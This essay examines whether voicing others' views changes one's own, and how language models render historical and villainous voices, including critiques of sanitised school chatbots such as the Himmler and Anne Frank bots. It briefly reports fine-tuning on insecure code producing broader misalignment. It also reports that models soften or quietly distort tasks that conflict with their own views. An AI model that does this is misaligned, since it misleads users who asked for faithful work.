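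Janis and King thought the improvisers had convinced themselves. Someone who has to make up a case looks for reasons in its favour, stops looking for reasons against it, and tends to choose arguments she finds persuasive herself. An actor who recites a slaveholder's speech from a script does none of this, so on their account he is less likely to be persuaded by it than a student who has to compose one. Festinger and Carlsmith called the evidence for this explanation "not altogether conclusive". The 1954 talks were also about forecasts, such as how many cinemas would survive competition from television. Few people care much about such forecasts, and they may hold moral convictions more firmly.

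### A dollar for a lie

Festinger and Carlsmith had a different explanation, which they tested on male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, then half an hour giving pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then told some of them that his assistant was away, and offered them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, a woman secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. A control group told her nothing. Finally, an interviewer who seemed to belong to another study asked each student to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. The interviewer didn't know which group the student was in.

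The control group averaged −0.45 and the twenty-dollar group −0.05, which is not a significant difference. The students paid only one dollar to lie averaged +1.35, so they came closest to believing the lie.

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts this. It holds that people find it uncomfortable to have thoughts that clash, such as "the pegs were dull" and "I said they were fun". The total discomfort depends on

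D / (D + C),

where D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with what the person said and C is the sum of those that fit it. If D is 3 and C is 1, the ratio is 3/4, and if C rises to 9, it falls to 1/4. Twenty dollars is a good reason to tell a lie, so it makes C large. A student with one dollar has little excuse and can't take back what he said, but he can decide that the pegs weren't so bad.

Extra improvising can't explain why the one-dollar students changed more than the twenty-dollar students. The researchers recorded the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing how much each student had been paid. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five ratings, including persuasiveness.

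The experiment had only 20 students in each group after the researchers discarded the data of 11 others, five of whom had guessed that the experiment was really about the payment. It also differs from role-play because the students were lying to someone who was supposed to believe them, whereas an actor and his audience both know that he is playing a part. According to dissonance theory, the part should work like the twenty dollars, because it gives the actor a good reason for saying what he doesn't think.

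### Does it matter whether people choose to do it?

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own view, reminding some that they could refuse and telling others to start. The theory predicts that people who feel free will change their minds more, since they can't blame the experimenter. If so, a student whose teacher assigns her a planter's speech should shift toward the planter's views less than one who volunteers for it.

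In the largest test so far, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In nearly all of them, students had to write in support of a rise in tuition fees, which they strongly opposed. The instructions said that a university committee already had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted arguments in favour, whatever the writer's own opinion. A third group wrote about other policies the committee might look into.

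The researchers had published their plan in advance. After exclusions, the main analysis included 3,822 students, 2,724 of whom had also given their opinion at least a week earlier. The ratings below use scales from 1 to 9, and a higher opinion rating means more support for the policy.

| Group | Felt free to decline | Opinion afterwards | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
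| Argued for the policy, told to start | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote on other policies, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel freer but did not affect their opinions. The difference between the first two groups was −0.03 standard deviations, slightly in the wrong direction. Arguing for the policy did affect them. Students in the first group ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote on other policies, or 0.31 when comparing how much each group changed.

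The shift was about half a point on a nine-point scale. On average, students who had just argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them, though a few could have changed their views a lot. The researchers asked for opinions right after the students wrote an essay for no more than five minutes, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted until the next day.

The study doesn't show what caused the shift. As dissonance theory predicts, students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than those who didn't. But among students in the first group, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which discomfort drives the change. Vaidis and colleagues can't rule out Janis and King's explanation that thinking of arguments is persuasive in itself. That explanation seems simpler, since it requires neither choice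 nor discomfort.

Critics replied that the students who were supposed to have no choice rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies with even higher ratings in such groups had still been presented as support for the theory. They also found an average of about 17 people per condition across 104 earlier studies. In groups that small, chance alone can produce large differences. The critics' point doesn't affect the comparison with the third group, but it leaves open whether a firmer order would protect people from changing their views. A graded school assignment may feel firmer than the order in this study did.

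### Actors in a brain scanner

Professional actors voice other people's views for years, so they should be a good test, but researchers have mostly studied what happens during a role. In *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019) scanned the brains of 15 actors trained at a Canadian university in the tradition of Konstantin Stanislavski, who taught actors to live through a character's circumstances as their own. In separate scans, the actors silently answered questions such as "Would you tell your parents if you fell in love?" as themselves, on behalf of a close friend, as themselves with a British accent, and as Romeo or Juliet.

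When the actors answered in character, they showed less activity in parts of the frontal lobe involved in thinking about oneself. Brown and colleagues suggest that acting may involve a "loss of self". But answering in a British accent produced a similar, weaker pattern, although the actors kept their own identity and answers. Reduced activity in these areas therefore can't be a sign that someone has taken on another person's values. The researchers also acknowledge that the reduction may have a more mundane explanation, since the actors already knew what they themselves would do but had to make up answers for Romeo.

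Another area, towards the back of the brain, was more active when the actors were in character than in any other condition. The researchers connect this with what acting teachers call "split consciousness", in which an actor is both himself and someone else. If they are right, actors keep track of the difference between themselves and the part, much as Collingwood's historian knows that she is not Becket. This is speculative, because the same area is also involved in attention, memory and mental imagery.

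Greaves (2026), in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, describes a later study in which pairs of actors wore portable brain sensors while rehearsing *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Areas at the front of the brain responded less to an actor's own name during acting than during control tasks. Greaves also reports that a replication of the Romeo and Juliet study is under way, and that very little is known about how acting affects thought and behaviour. Neither experiment tested the actors' opinions after the role ended. A better test would ask the cast of a play about duelling for their views on duelling before rehearsals begin and again after the last night, and compare their answers with those of stagehands who heard the same lines every evening.

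### Belief that arrives without a decision

The best evidence on the effects of years of practice comes from fieldwork. In the 1980s the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann spent time with people who practised magic in and around London, and she described them in *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989). Most were educated, middle-class people with ordinary jobs. They joined out of curiosity, enjoyed the rituals, and began to interpret events as magicians do. Few had weighed the evidence for magic and decided that it worked. Luhrmann called the change in interpretation "interpretive drift", meaning a slow and often unnoticed shift in how people make sense of events as they become involved in an activity.

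A newcomer to magic first learns what to notice, such as the symbols on tarot cards or the phases of the moon. Suppose she takes part in a ritual to help a friend find work. If the friend gets a job, she remembers the ritual. If he makes peace with his brother instead, a more experienced member suggests that the ritual worked in an unexpected way. After a year, she can recall many successes, and coincidence no longer seems enough to explain them. Meditation and visualisation also give her vivid experiences that seem to need explaining. She may work out a justification only when an outsider asks for one. Luhrmann heard magicians defend their practice as literally effective at one moment and as psychology or metaphor at another.

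Luhrmann took part in rituals, went through initiations, and found herself interpreting events as the magicians did, but she did not come to accept that magic works. She gave a practical reason, which was that agreeing with the magicians would have undermined the observer's account she was there to write.

Luhrmann's fieldwork had no control group to show how much practising magic changed people's beliefs, and those who sign up for a course in magic may already be half persuaded. The beliefs that drifted were also mainly about causes. Values might drift in a similar way, so that someone who spent years practising an officer's code began to hear insults where he had once heard jokes, but the study doesn't show that this happens.

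### Which conditions seem to matter?

The most direct experimental evidence is for improvising, but that evidence dates from the 1950s, and the 2024 replication had no group that read out a prepared text. Repetition may matter more. The magicians practised for months or years, while none of these experiments lasted longer than an afternoon. A class that reads a planter's letters aloud once is therefore probably at less risk of absorbing his views than a student who invents new arguments for him every week.

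The evidence on commitment is mixed. Luhrmann's magicians had friends in their groups and had gone through initiations, so they had something to lose by concluding that the rituals did nothing. Festinger and Carlsmith's students committed themselves by telling a stranger something untrue. But in the 2024 replication, agreeing freely to write made no difference, so a signature on a consent form may be too weak a commitment to have any effect.

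A shared understanding that the words aren't the speaker's own opinion does not seem to fully protect the speaker's views from changing. Students in the replication were asked to write arguments regardless of what they personally thought, and their opinions still moved. But they also believed that a committee would use their arguments to make a real decision, unlike actors giving a speech in a play. An experiment could separate the effect of this belief from that of the shared understanding by telling half the writers that their essays were lines for a character.

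Being able to leave the role may also limit the drift. An actor goes home after the performance, and Luhrmann had a university to return to and a book to write. But none of these studies compared people who could leave the role with people who couldn't.

### Where the comparison with a language model fails

Unlike a person, a language model can return to the state it was in before giving a speech. An instruction to speak as a planter doesn't change the model's weights, so in a new conversation that contains nothing from the old one, it computes the same probabilities as if it had never played the part. Within the same conversation, the planter's speech remains in the text the model is continuing, so it can affect later answers even after the user ends the role. Some chatbots also save notes from earlier conversations and add them to new ones. In both cases, deleting the text removes the influence.

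Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects can carry over into new conversations, as the effects of practice do in people. But it differs from self-persuasion because the training examples can be speeches that somebody else wrote, and the model doesn't have to think of arguments or find them convincing. The difference between improvising a speech and reading one may therefore not apply to fine-tuning.

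Training on insecure code does no wider damage when the prompts ask for such code. The request seems to work like Festinger's twenty dollars, by supplying an outside reason for the behaviour, but discomfort isn't needed to explain the result. Training may strengthen whichever character the examples best suggest, which is a careless or malicious author when the flaws are unrequested and one who follows instructions when they are requested.

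Dissonance theory also assumes that people want their thoughts to agree, and nobody has shown that language models have this motive. Models do learn from text in which speakers are mostly consistent, so a model writing as a planter may keep up his opinions for the same reason it keeps up his spelling. The half-point shift among students therefore can't tell us how large a shift to expect in a model. The lasting effect could be zero after a prompt and far larger after fine-tuning.

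## How does a language model produce a period voice, and how faithful is it?

Prompts and fine-tuning are also the basic ways to get a period voice out of a modern model. Either way, the model has already learned mostly from recent writing, and its developers have trained it to be a helpful and inoffensive Assistant. Both kinds of training affect how it speaks as a planter.

### Five routes to a voice

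The easiest way to get a period voice is to instruct the model to use one. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) includes the instruction for a game set in Vienna in June 1936, in which the player is a time traveller investigating why someone murdered the philosopher Moritz Schlick. The model has to play the people the traveller meets, keep to the historical facts, and stay plausible where it invents. It must supply the characters' opinions from what it learned in training, and its knowledge of later events can get in the way. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it answer questions as if in 1914. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of the answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known", which nobody in 1914 would have written.

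A developer can also put examples in the prompt for the model to imitate, but this passes on any faults in the examples. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) gives a prompt for Abraham Lincoln with ten sample answers. In one, he says he remained "steadfast in my commitment to justice and equality". A model that copies this answer will misrepresent Lincoln, who told a crowd in Illinois in 1858 that he had never favoured the social and political equality of the races.

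Authentic examples didn't help GPT-4o much either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then used a small model trained to date texts to estimate when each continuation was written. Most of GPT-4o's seemed to come from the twenty-first century. On a measure where 0 means the estimated dates match those of real period passages, it scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty.

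Retrieval adds the person's own writings to the prompt. A program searches a store of them for passages relevant to the user's question and inserts what it finds. The prompt in *Who are you?* (2026), for example, combines an autobiography with relevant past messages, from which the model is supposed to pick up the person's style, personality and history. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, and it provides real evidence, but only about what the person wrote down. A planter may have written a great deal about cotton prices without ever using the terms in which a modern student asks about race. If the search finds nothing useful, the model has to improvise. *BaiJia* (2024), a collection of material for role-playing Chinese historical figures, also mentions the difficulty of working with surviving sources.

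Fine-tuning puts the voice into the weights, so the model needs less prompting to keep it up. *Character-LLM* (2023) did this with scenes from a person's life, such as the young Beethoven arguing with Haydn in Vienna over how to play a piece, a method that *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025) calls "Experience Upload". Developers often have another model write such scenes, and its mistakes then become part of the training data. Zhang, Nie and colleagues found in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* that models struggle to notice when a character knows too much or too little, so checking the scenes automatically is unreliable.

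Fine-tuning on real period texts avoids that problem, and it improved style more than content. After Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens trained the smaller GPT-4o on about 2,000 period passages, its score on the dating measure fell to 0.002, almost a perfect match. For a harder test, they fine-tuned it on answers to questions that people understood differently a century ago. Many then blamed beriberi on a fungus, for example. Experts who had to pick the real answer from four chose it 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent of the time, and answers from the two models without fine-tuning 14 per cent combined. Judging whether a single answer was plausible proved much harder, as the researchers show when they ask, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

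Character training is fine-tuning that aims to give a model a lasting outlook and self-description as well as a voice. The examples must therefore show how the character judges many situations, and training adjusts the weights so that the model makes such judgements by default. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. *CRPO* reports that standard reinforcement learning methods often make role-playing models less faithful and more uniform in style, because they reward completing the task over staying in character.

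### A test covering a century of writing

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at period style. The best evidence comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided famous authors, whose words a model might have memorised.

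Each question comes with a description of who is answering. One question is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way and founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay intervened. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British government report, which credits Macaulay. It is authentic period prose, but it expresses the views of the people Basu was arguing against.

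For 520 of the simpler questions, a judge model compares the answer with the original without knowing which is which, and the answer passes if it is at least as good. The other 346 need finer grading, so the judge compares each answer with several others, some real and some flawed. A method similar to chess ratings then gives every answer a strength θ, such that

P(answer A beats answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

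The researchers convert these strengths into scores, set so that an average authentic answer gets 90 out of 100. In one question, an American military engineer in 1861 discusses whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and its answer scored 16, probably because it was too certain about the outcome.

Two smaller models judge style. One estimates the date of an answer, and the other estimates whether a person or a language model wrote it. Both compare the answer with real passages of similar length from around the same time.

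| Model | Filling gaps in texts | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Date of style | Human-sounding style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period texts | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
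| Talkie-1930, tuned to follow instructions | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

GPT-6 Astra's style is four years too modern on average, compared with 79 years for GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra is weaker at writing a passage or a line of dialogue that suits a particular speaker, scoring about 71, while authentic text averages 90. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period texts improved its style and its writing in context but made it worse at filling gaps. The researchers give little weight to the last column because fine-tuning easily raises that score.

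Talkie-1930, a period-only model trained on texts from before 1931, beats GPT-4o at writing in context but falls far behind the leading commercial models. It did better on a second test, which compared the probabilities each model assigned to authentic and wrong answers. On the writing questions, Talkie's basic version assigned the highest probability to an authentic answer 24.9 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. Talkie may therefore be a better guide to which sentences were likely in its period, even though it is worse at composing a good answer.

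The recent models use the description of the speaker and don't just produce a generic old-fashioned voice. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the speaker, its score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

But when the researchers read the answers, they found that frontier models overplay the differences between old prose and present norms. The models make characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where the originals wouldn't, and they make women exaggeratedly pious. The researchers call the first fault "Wardour Street", after a London street once known for imitation antiques. They don't count how often either fault occurs, so this is weaker evidence than the scores, but it does show how a model can get the decade right and still misrepresent the people.

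Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can often recognise a caricature they have just written. When they had to choose between one of their own low-scoring answers and the authentic one, they rejected their own 71 to 84 per cent of the time. Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the caricatures.

*Chronologic* has no separate score for values. Many of its questions concern facts, grammar or arithmetic, and published writing over-represents educated people. Its judgements of context are also uncertain. Human readers who compared pairs of answers agreed with one another 66.7 per cent of the time and with the automatic ranking 68.9 per cent of the time, though the researchers deliberately included many close calls. Because Claude models served as the judges, the researchers left them out of the comparison.

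### Characters with bad values

Fiction tests more directly whether models can voice values that their developers trained them to avoid. In the Moral RolePlay test, Yi and colleagues found that models portrayed villains less faithfully than moral paragons. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, where the average score fell by 0.43. It fell by only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. This matters for history because most people who held values we now reject were not out to cause harm, and a planter protecting his income, for example, has more in common with the egoists than with the villains.

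The judge models list every inconsistency with the character's profile and rate each from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times, with one inconsistency rated 3 and another rated 2, gets 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. If paragons and villains speak about equally often, the gap of 0.59 between their averages amounts to roughly one extra point of inconsistency per performance. That is a consistent weakness but hardly a collapse.

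Relying on model judges is a larger concern. A judge trained to be kind and honest may make the same mistakes about how a subtle liar behaves as the model it is judging. Among villains, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness lost the most points. In one scene, a fantasy queen must charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her shout insults, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of veiled provocations. GLM-4.6 had the best villain average, at 2.96. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.48, although users ranked it near the top as a general chatbot.

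Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but this comparison can't show that because commercial models differ in too many ways. Jun, Choi and colleagues (*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, 2026) provide better evidence. They tested a model before and after preference training, which teaches it to favour answers people prefer. Fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67 out of 100, while fidelity to immoral ones fell from 13.44 to 7.01. Performances also got much worse when they rewrote profiles to make the same character immoral, so the immoral characters probably weren't just harder to play for some unrelated reason.

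The version of Moral RolePlay Yi and colleagues published in July 2026 still covers only models from 2025. Jun and colleagues used different tests, so their scores aren't comparable, but they found the same weakness in all five open models they tried, including the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Human raters saw the same pattern. The problem has therefore persisted through at least one generation of models, though neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

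### What the model brings to every part

A character can sound right and still act like the Assistant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, describe each choice a character makes with a simple formula:

P(action | persona, story so far) ∝ q(action) × w(action),

where q is how strongly the persona calls for an action and w is how willing the model is to produce it whatever the persona. Suppose an officer's persona favours a duel over a quiet word by four to one, but the model favours the quiet word by nine to one. The products are 4 for the duel and 9 for the quiet word, so he fights about three times in ten.

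To separate the two influences, the researchers stopped 40 stories partway through and let six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they removed the persona, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories, and had the model choose again. A judge model rated the forcefulness of every action, with giving way at the low end of the scale and crossing a line, by means such as violence, theft or deception, at the high end.

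The characters kept their identities in interviews held during the stories, averaging 87 to 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits. But in the 2,824 decisions by characters who passed these checks, the choice the model made without the persona already suited the character about three-quarters of the time. The persona demonstrably changed how forceful the action was in only 7 to 18 per cent of decisions, depending on the model. One character, Isolde Varne, put her own supremacy above any moral restraint and described this perfectly in every interview. Yet when her persona called for force, she backed down, as the model did without her persona.

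Despite this caution, characters crossed a line 80 per cent of the time when the persona called for it. The models also did so 66 per cent of the time without the persona, so the situation accounted for much of this behaviour. When the persona did call for crossing a line, characters still fell short 20 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it called only for pressing a point. Small hesitations may add up over a long story. Characters achieved a goal at the end of only 7 of the 240 continuations, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict.

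These results depend on a model's interpretation of what each persona calls for. None of the characters is historical, and all the personas were given in prompts. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning would reduce the model's limitations, but *RoleCDE* (2026) suggests that it can. In moral dilemmas, models tended to follow their safety training instead of their assigned role, and fine-tuning made their choices fit the role better.

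### Softening and caricature

A period voice can be unfaithful through softening or caricature, which call for different remedies. Softening makes a person's values milder or closer to ours than they were, which critics call sanitisation when the person is historical. Caricature exaggerates whatever distinguishes the person from us. Lincoln's sample answer is softened, and the needlessly pious heroines are caricatures. Safety training may also produce caricature, as with Yi's shouting queen, because models seem to produce open rage more easily than patient deceit.

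Suppose a student asks a model playing a planter of the 1850s about slavery. A faithful version might argue, as the Virginian lawyer George Fitzhugh did in *Cannibals All!* (1857), that slaves live better than factory workers in the North, whose employers owe them nothing once they are too old to work. A softened version says that he inherited a regrettable system and hopes it will end. A caricature enjoys cruelty and gives no reasons. From the softened version, the student would wrongly conclude that planters secretly agreed with her, and from the caricature, that only cruel people defended slavery. Neither would prepare her to recognise an argument like Fitzhugh's if somebody made one today.

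Models may also soften views that they ascribe to someone else. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that models carried out tasks less faithfully when the content conflicted with their own views. The gap was 7.2 percentage points in a small version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 in a larger one. A third-person summary of Fitzhugh's views could therefore be milder than his book.

Correcting a model's tendency to soften a character can lead it to caricature instead. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) tests whether models stay in role. A model playing a game's antagonist loses marks if the character shows remorse when players appeal to him, and gets full marks if he is consistently threatening, contemptuous or coldly amused. This is a sensible way to detect softening in a game, but applied to the planter, it would reward caricature and penalise a voice like that of Fitzhugh, who presented himself as the workers'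 friend.

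## Why have historical-figure chatbots in schools been called sanitised?

The complaint that chatbots sanitise the past goes back at least to January 2023, when Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer at Amazon, released Historical Figures, an iPhone app that used GPT-3 to simulate conversations with some 20,000 notable people. Chadda hoped that students frustrated by passive lessons would eventually learn from it. According to Science Times' *Historical Figures AI App Criticized For Giving Inaccurate Versions of Deceased Individuals*, the App Store listed it under education for children aged nine and older, and the news outlet Metro criticised it for giving them a "sanitized version" of its worst characters.

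### Nazis who said they were sorry

A striking example is the app's version of Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and organised much of the Holocaust. The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* quotes it as saying that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he had come to regret them. In October 1943, the real Himmler told SS generals at Posen that killing the Jews was a glorious page in their history, and praised them for staying decent while they did it. A student who relied only on the app would think he had lost control of his subordinates and felt sorry afterwards.

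NBC News got similar answers from other characters. *AI bot that lets you chat with Jesus, Hitler is latest GPT-3* (Ingram) reports that the app's Hitler called the murder of the Jews "a terrible mistake" but also "necessary", and that Reinhard Heydrich, another architect of the Holocaust, called it a tragedy. *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, notes that the app's Joseph Goebbels claimed he had tried to prevent violence against Jews. The real Goebbels helped start the pogrom of November 1938. Zane Cooper, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who tried the app, told the Post it was as if all these ghosts had hired "the same PR consultants".

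Other characters defended their actions, though not always as the real people would have. The app's Jefferson Davis, president of the Confederacy, called slavery necessary for order in the South. The real Davis went further, telling the Confederate Congress in 1861 that a superior race had civilised the people it enslaved. The app's Pol Pot said that "genocide was a necessary step". This is a caricature, because it makes him confess in his accusers' terms. The real Pol Pot told a journalist in 1997 that his conscience was clear and that he had not come to kill people.

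Chadda told NBC News that he wanted accurate replies but did not want dead Nazis spreading hatred, so when he detected racist, sexist or hateful output, he omitted the reply. A filter like this changes the character, because users see only the replies that remain. In a hypothetical example, a model asked 100 times for Himmler's opinion of Jews writes 80 hateful replies and 20 contrite ones, and the filter removes 76 of the hateful ones. Users then see 24 replies, 20 of them contrite, even though 80 of the model's original 100 portrayed Himmler accurately.

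The filter can't be the whole cause, since the model itself wrote the contrite replies. The filter also let some ugly material through. When NBC News asked the app's Heydrich for his opinion of Jews in general, he said that governments must take "decisive action" to protect their people from threats. The reply contains no hateful words, but as an answer to that question it justifies persecution.

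Chadda also argued that lies from Himmler might be realistic, because politicians are not always honest. The real Himmler did lie about the camps. In April 1945, he told Norbert Masur, a representative of the World Jewish Congress, that they had built crematoria because of epidemics. A simulated Himmler could faithfully repeat that lie, but students would need to know it was a lie, and the app gave only a general warning that its characters might not be historically accurate.

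Cooper also asked the app's Henry Ford about antisemitism, and the chatbot replied that his reputation rested on "a few isolated incidents". Ford's newspaper had attacked Jews week after week for nearly two years from 1920. In 1927, facing a libel suit, Ford apologised publicly and claimed not to have known what his paper was printing. A faithful Ford chatbot therefore needs to represent him at a particular date, because playing the matter down is plausible for 1927 but badly wrong for 1921.

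### Jefferson, Tubman and Obama

Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, took more care. In March 2023 it launched a pilot of Khanmigo, a tutor built on GPT-4 that also let students talk to simulated figures such as George Washington, Cleopatra and Martin Luther King Jr. Bidarian reports in *Meet Khan Academy's chatbot tutor* that the developers programmed these figures not to comment on anything after their lifetimes. When she asked the Albert Einstein chatbot how accurately the film *Oppenheimer* portrayed Einstein, it declined to answer.

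She also asked Thomas Jefferson about slavery. He replied that his views "were fraught with contradiction", that he had publicly called slavery morally wrong, and that he had owned over 600 people in his lifetime. The reply is direct, but it hardly sounds like Jefferson. It sounds like a modern biographer adding up the people he owned over his lifetime and finding a contradiction in his views. It describes those views accurately, in the first person, but doesn't portray the man. The lines Bidarian quotes also leave out Jefferson's suggestion, in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, that Black people were inferior in body and mind. A student would need to know this to understand how a man who called slavery wrong could go on owning people.

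That July, the Washington Post journalist Gillian Brokell published an interview with Khanmigo's simulation of Harriet Tubman, who escaped slavery and led others to freedom. The website 21Ninety reports that Brokell was relieved the bot spoke modern conversational English, but that it said little beyond what people learn about Tubman at school and failed some of the Post's accuracy tests. *Poor facsimile*, by atg-abhishek, says she also faulted it for not engaging with critical race theory. If so, that criticism was unfair, because legal scholars developed the theory decades after Tubman died in 1913.

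Many Black readers objected to the interview with the Harriet Tubman chatbot itself. Kaitlyn Greenidge, an editor at Harper's Bazaar, attacked the idea that an algorithm could approximate the consciousness of "one of our greatest liberators". Black Enterprise's *Khan Academy Is On The Wrong Side Of History And Intelligence* describes many Black Twitter users as horrified. Tubman could not read or write, so her words survive only in other people's records, and the chatbot put another intermediary between her and the reader.

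In June 2023, Education Week had tested a different kind of persona bot, on the platform Character.AI. Klein (2023), in *We Asked an Obama Chatbot About the President's Education Record*, questioned it about policies she had covered as a reporter throughout Barack Obama's presidency. She worded some questions to trick it. When she asked why Obama had opposed the Every Student Succeeds Act, which he had actually supported and signed, the bot gave reasons and then said that Congress had enough votes to override his veto. It also said that he had been too hands-off with the states, then said in its next answer that he had gone too far in imposing his values on them.

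Klein was most surprised that the bot sounded more like Obama's critics than like Obama. At one point it said of the whole school system, "I own my failure." Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told her that a model without enough material on how a character would answer a question uses what other people have said about it.

The Obama chatbot apologised for his education policy about as readily as the other app's Himmler chatbot apologised for genocide. This suggests that the Nazi chatbots' regret did not come only from an effort to keep hate speech out of an app. Models may tend to apologise when asked a critical question, whoever they are playing. However, the two products used different software, and Klein's test was a single conversation.

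### Anne Frank without the Nazis

SchoolAI, a company in Utah, sells teachers customisable chatbots for their classes. In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried its Anne Frank chatbot. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that it avoided saying who was responsible for her death. "Instead of focusing on blame," it told Schönemann, people should remember the importance of learning from the past. It then asked him how understanding history could help to build a more tolerant world.

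Schönemann objected that the Anne Frank chatbot "violates every premise of Holocaust-education". He also called it a kind of grave-robbing, disrespectful to Frank and her family. Making the bot's answers more accurate could meet the first objection but not the second.

When a user asked SchoolAI's Anne Frank chatbot "Who killed you?", it said that she had died of illness in a concentration camp and suggested focusing on a better future. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), published within days of the criticism, attributes such answers to instructions that the model keep answers short, stay in character and stick to the lesson's theme. SchoolAI says it found nothing in the prompts that directly minimised the Holocaust.

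The instructions can explain why the answer was short and returned to an uplifting theme. Staying in character doesn't explain why it left out the Nazis, because Anne Frank knew who was hunting her and wrote about it. In October 1942 she wrote in her diary that no two groups on earth were greater enemies than the Germans and the Jews. The bot showed only her hopeful side. The diary does contain the famous July 1944 sentence about people being good at heart, but two months earlier she had written of a human urge to rage and kill.

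SchoolAI changed its prompts so that historical figures would answer hard questions directly and add context, even when this meant stepping out of character. In the company's example of a new answer, Anne Frank says that she died in Bergen-Belsen in early 1945, after her family had spent over two years in hiding. A bracketed note explains that the Nazi regime orchestrated the Holocaust. She then says that despite the tragedy she believed in the goodness of people.

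This is much better than the old answer because it tells students who was responsible. But it mentions the Nazis only in the note, and the voice is as consoling as before. It also describes Anne Frank's death and then assures the student of her faith in people, as though that faith had survived the camps. Her last diary entry is from 1 August 1944, three days before her arrest. Hannah Goslar, a friend who spoke to her through a fence at Bergen-Belsen, remembered her in despair and convinced that both her parents were dead.

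The company also promised content warnings, pointers to reputable sources, guidelines for figures connected with atrocities, and an advisory board that would first decide how AI should represent real people.

### Schools in 2025 and 2026

Teachers continued to use such bots despite the controversy. *Can AI Make History Class More Fun for Students?* (Klein, 2025) describes Heather Brown, an elementary school teacher in Illinois who builds them with a platform called Magic School AI. Her students research a historical figure, chat with a simulation, and then dress up as the figure for a pretend wax museum. When Brown asked the bot playing Agatha Christie about Marvel films, it broke character and explained that they weren't around in Christie's lifetime. Brown says the platform would also alert a teacher that the student had gone off topic. These safeguards deal with anachronism and distraction,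 but they wouldn't stop a Himmler bot from expressing regret for the Holocaust, because the subject is on topic and from his lifetime.

Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots and AI Are Pushing the Boundaries Across US Classrooms* (2025) describes how Nate Fairchild asked his eighth-graders to summarise a disturbing passage from the Holocaust memoir *Night*. He then told them that he had customised a chatbot to answer their questions as its author, Elie Wiesel. In his 1986 Nobel speech, Wiesel had said, "No one may speak for the dead". Fairchild wondered aloud whether the exercise would get weird, but his students, who were used to such things, didn't say that it was strange.

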